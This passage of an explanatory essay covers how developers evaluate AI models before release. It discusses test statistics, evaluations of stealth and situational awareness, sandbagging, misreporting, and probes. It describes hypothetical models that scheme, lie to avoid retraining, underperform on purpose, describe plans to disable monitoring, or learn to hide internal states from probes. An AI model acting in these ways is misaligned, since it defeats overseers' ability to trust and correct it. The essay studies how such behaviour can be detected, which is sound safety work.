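Failing these checks is harder to interpret than failing the economists' tests. An adviser who values a large cleanup less than a smaller one within it has made a mistake, but a model that fails might be accurately reporting strange preferences. Passing is also limited evidence, because training could have produced both the statement and the action. The checks can establish that a model has a stable disposition to choose one thing over another, but not that staying is bad for it. That disposition may be enough to justify a small, reversible step such as letting the model leave. For an expensive step, a developer would also want activation readings taken before the model is asked anything about welfare.

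### Clearing a model for release

A release decision depends on how a model will act in situations that the tests only resemble, including when it has no reason to think anyone is watching. Mistakenly clearing a dangerous model can expose millions of users to it, which is a more serious error than delaying a product over a false alarm.

A large number of clean test results gives less assurance than it might seem to. If a model behaves well in all of 3,000 tests, its true rate of serious misbehaviour could still be as high as about 0.1% (the upper limit at 95% confidence), or about 1,000 incidents in a million conversations. Even this limit holds only if the tests are a fair sample of real use and the model behaves the same way in both.

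Developers can rely less on the model's intentions by arguing that it lacks the ability to do harm. *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness* takes this approach to scheming, in which a model knowingly deceives its developer while pursuing its own objective. Google DeepMind's tests measure whether a model can work out facts about its deployment and get around oversight. The argument is that a model that fails these tests very likely couldn't scheme successfully in real use.

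The argument assumes that the model tried to perform well, though it doesn't require knowing the model's goals. Developers have begun to examine this assumption. Google's assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks includes a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) separately examines whether deception could distort its evidence that the company's models are weak at deception and its evidence that they lack consistent dangerous goals.

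Output-based measures are more useful for stopping a release than for approving one. If a model describes a plan to disable its monitoring, its developer has good reason to investigate, whether or not the description reflects a stable goal. To approve a release, the developer also needs to estimate how often its tests miss a dangerous model. It can do this by running the tests on model organisms trained to misbehave, preferably with testers who don't know which models those are.

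### When a model has a reason to misreport

All the miss rates so far come from models that were not trying to defeat the measure. A model that would lose something by telling the truth, such as by being retrained, might give false answers to every question on the subject. Its errors would then be correlated because they served the same purpose, and a developer could not predict them from the miss rates of cooperative models.

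Denials are especially uninformative in this case. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous goal, and that a safe model would deny having one 99% of the time and a dangerous model 95% of the time. A denial then lowers the probability only from 10% to 9.6%, while an admission raises it to 36%. As with MASK, repeating the question or asking it without pressure doesn't help if the model lies consistently.

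Tests of ability have a similar asymmetry. A model can fail on purpose, but it can't succeed at something it is unable to do. Success is therefore good evidence of a dangerous ability, but failure is weak evidence of inability unless there is good evidence that the model tried. A developer can look for hidden ability by training the model briefly on similar tasks. If its score jumps after a few examples, it could probably do the tasks all along.

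When experimenters set a model's internal state themselves, they know the right answer, but a model could report an injected concept honestly and still lie about its goals. A correct report shows that the model can detect such a change, but a denial doesn't show that it can't. Gemma 3 27B denied many injections even though its activations contained evidence of them.

Probes have an advantage because a model has to control its activations, and not just its words, to mislead them. In the experiments by Aoki and colleagues, four models had little success at this. The advantage lasts only as long as developers don't train the model against the probe. That training could teach the model to hide the state from the probe, just as the penalty in Google's run taught a model to leave shortcuts out of its reasoning. The labels used to build probes are also a problem, because a probe that works on lies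 a model was told to tell may miss lies it tells for its own reasons. The best available test is to train a model organism to conceal a known goal and see whether the probe finds it, although the organism may hide its goal differently from a model that developed one without anyone intending it.

If software outside the model's control records what the model does, those records are harder to falsify than the model's account of why it did it. A developer can release a model to a small group first, limit what it can access, and compare its logged actions with its behaviour in tests. This catches a model that behaves worse in real use than in tests, but not one that misbehaves only when it has an opportunity the limited release doesn't offer.
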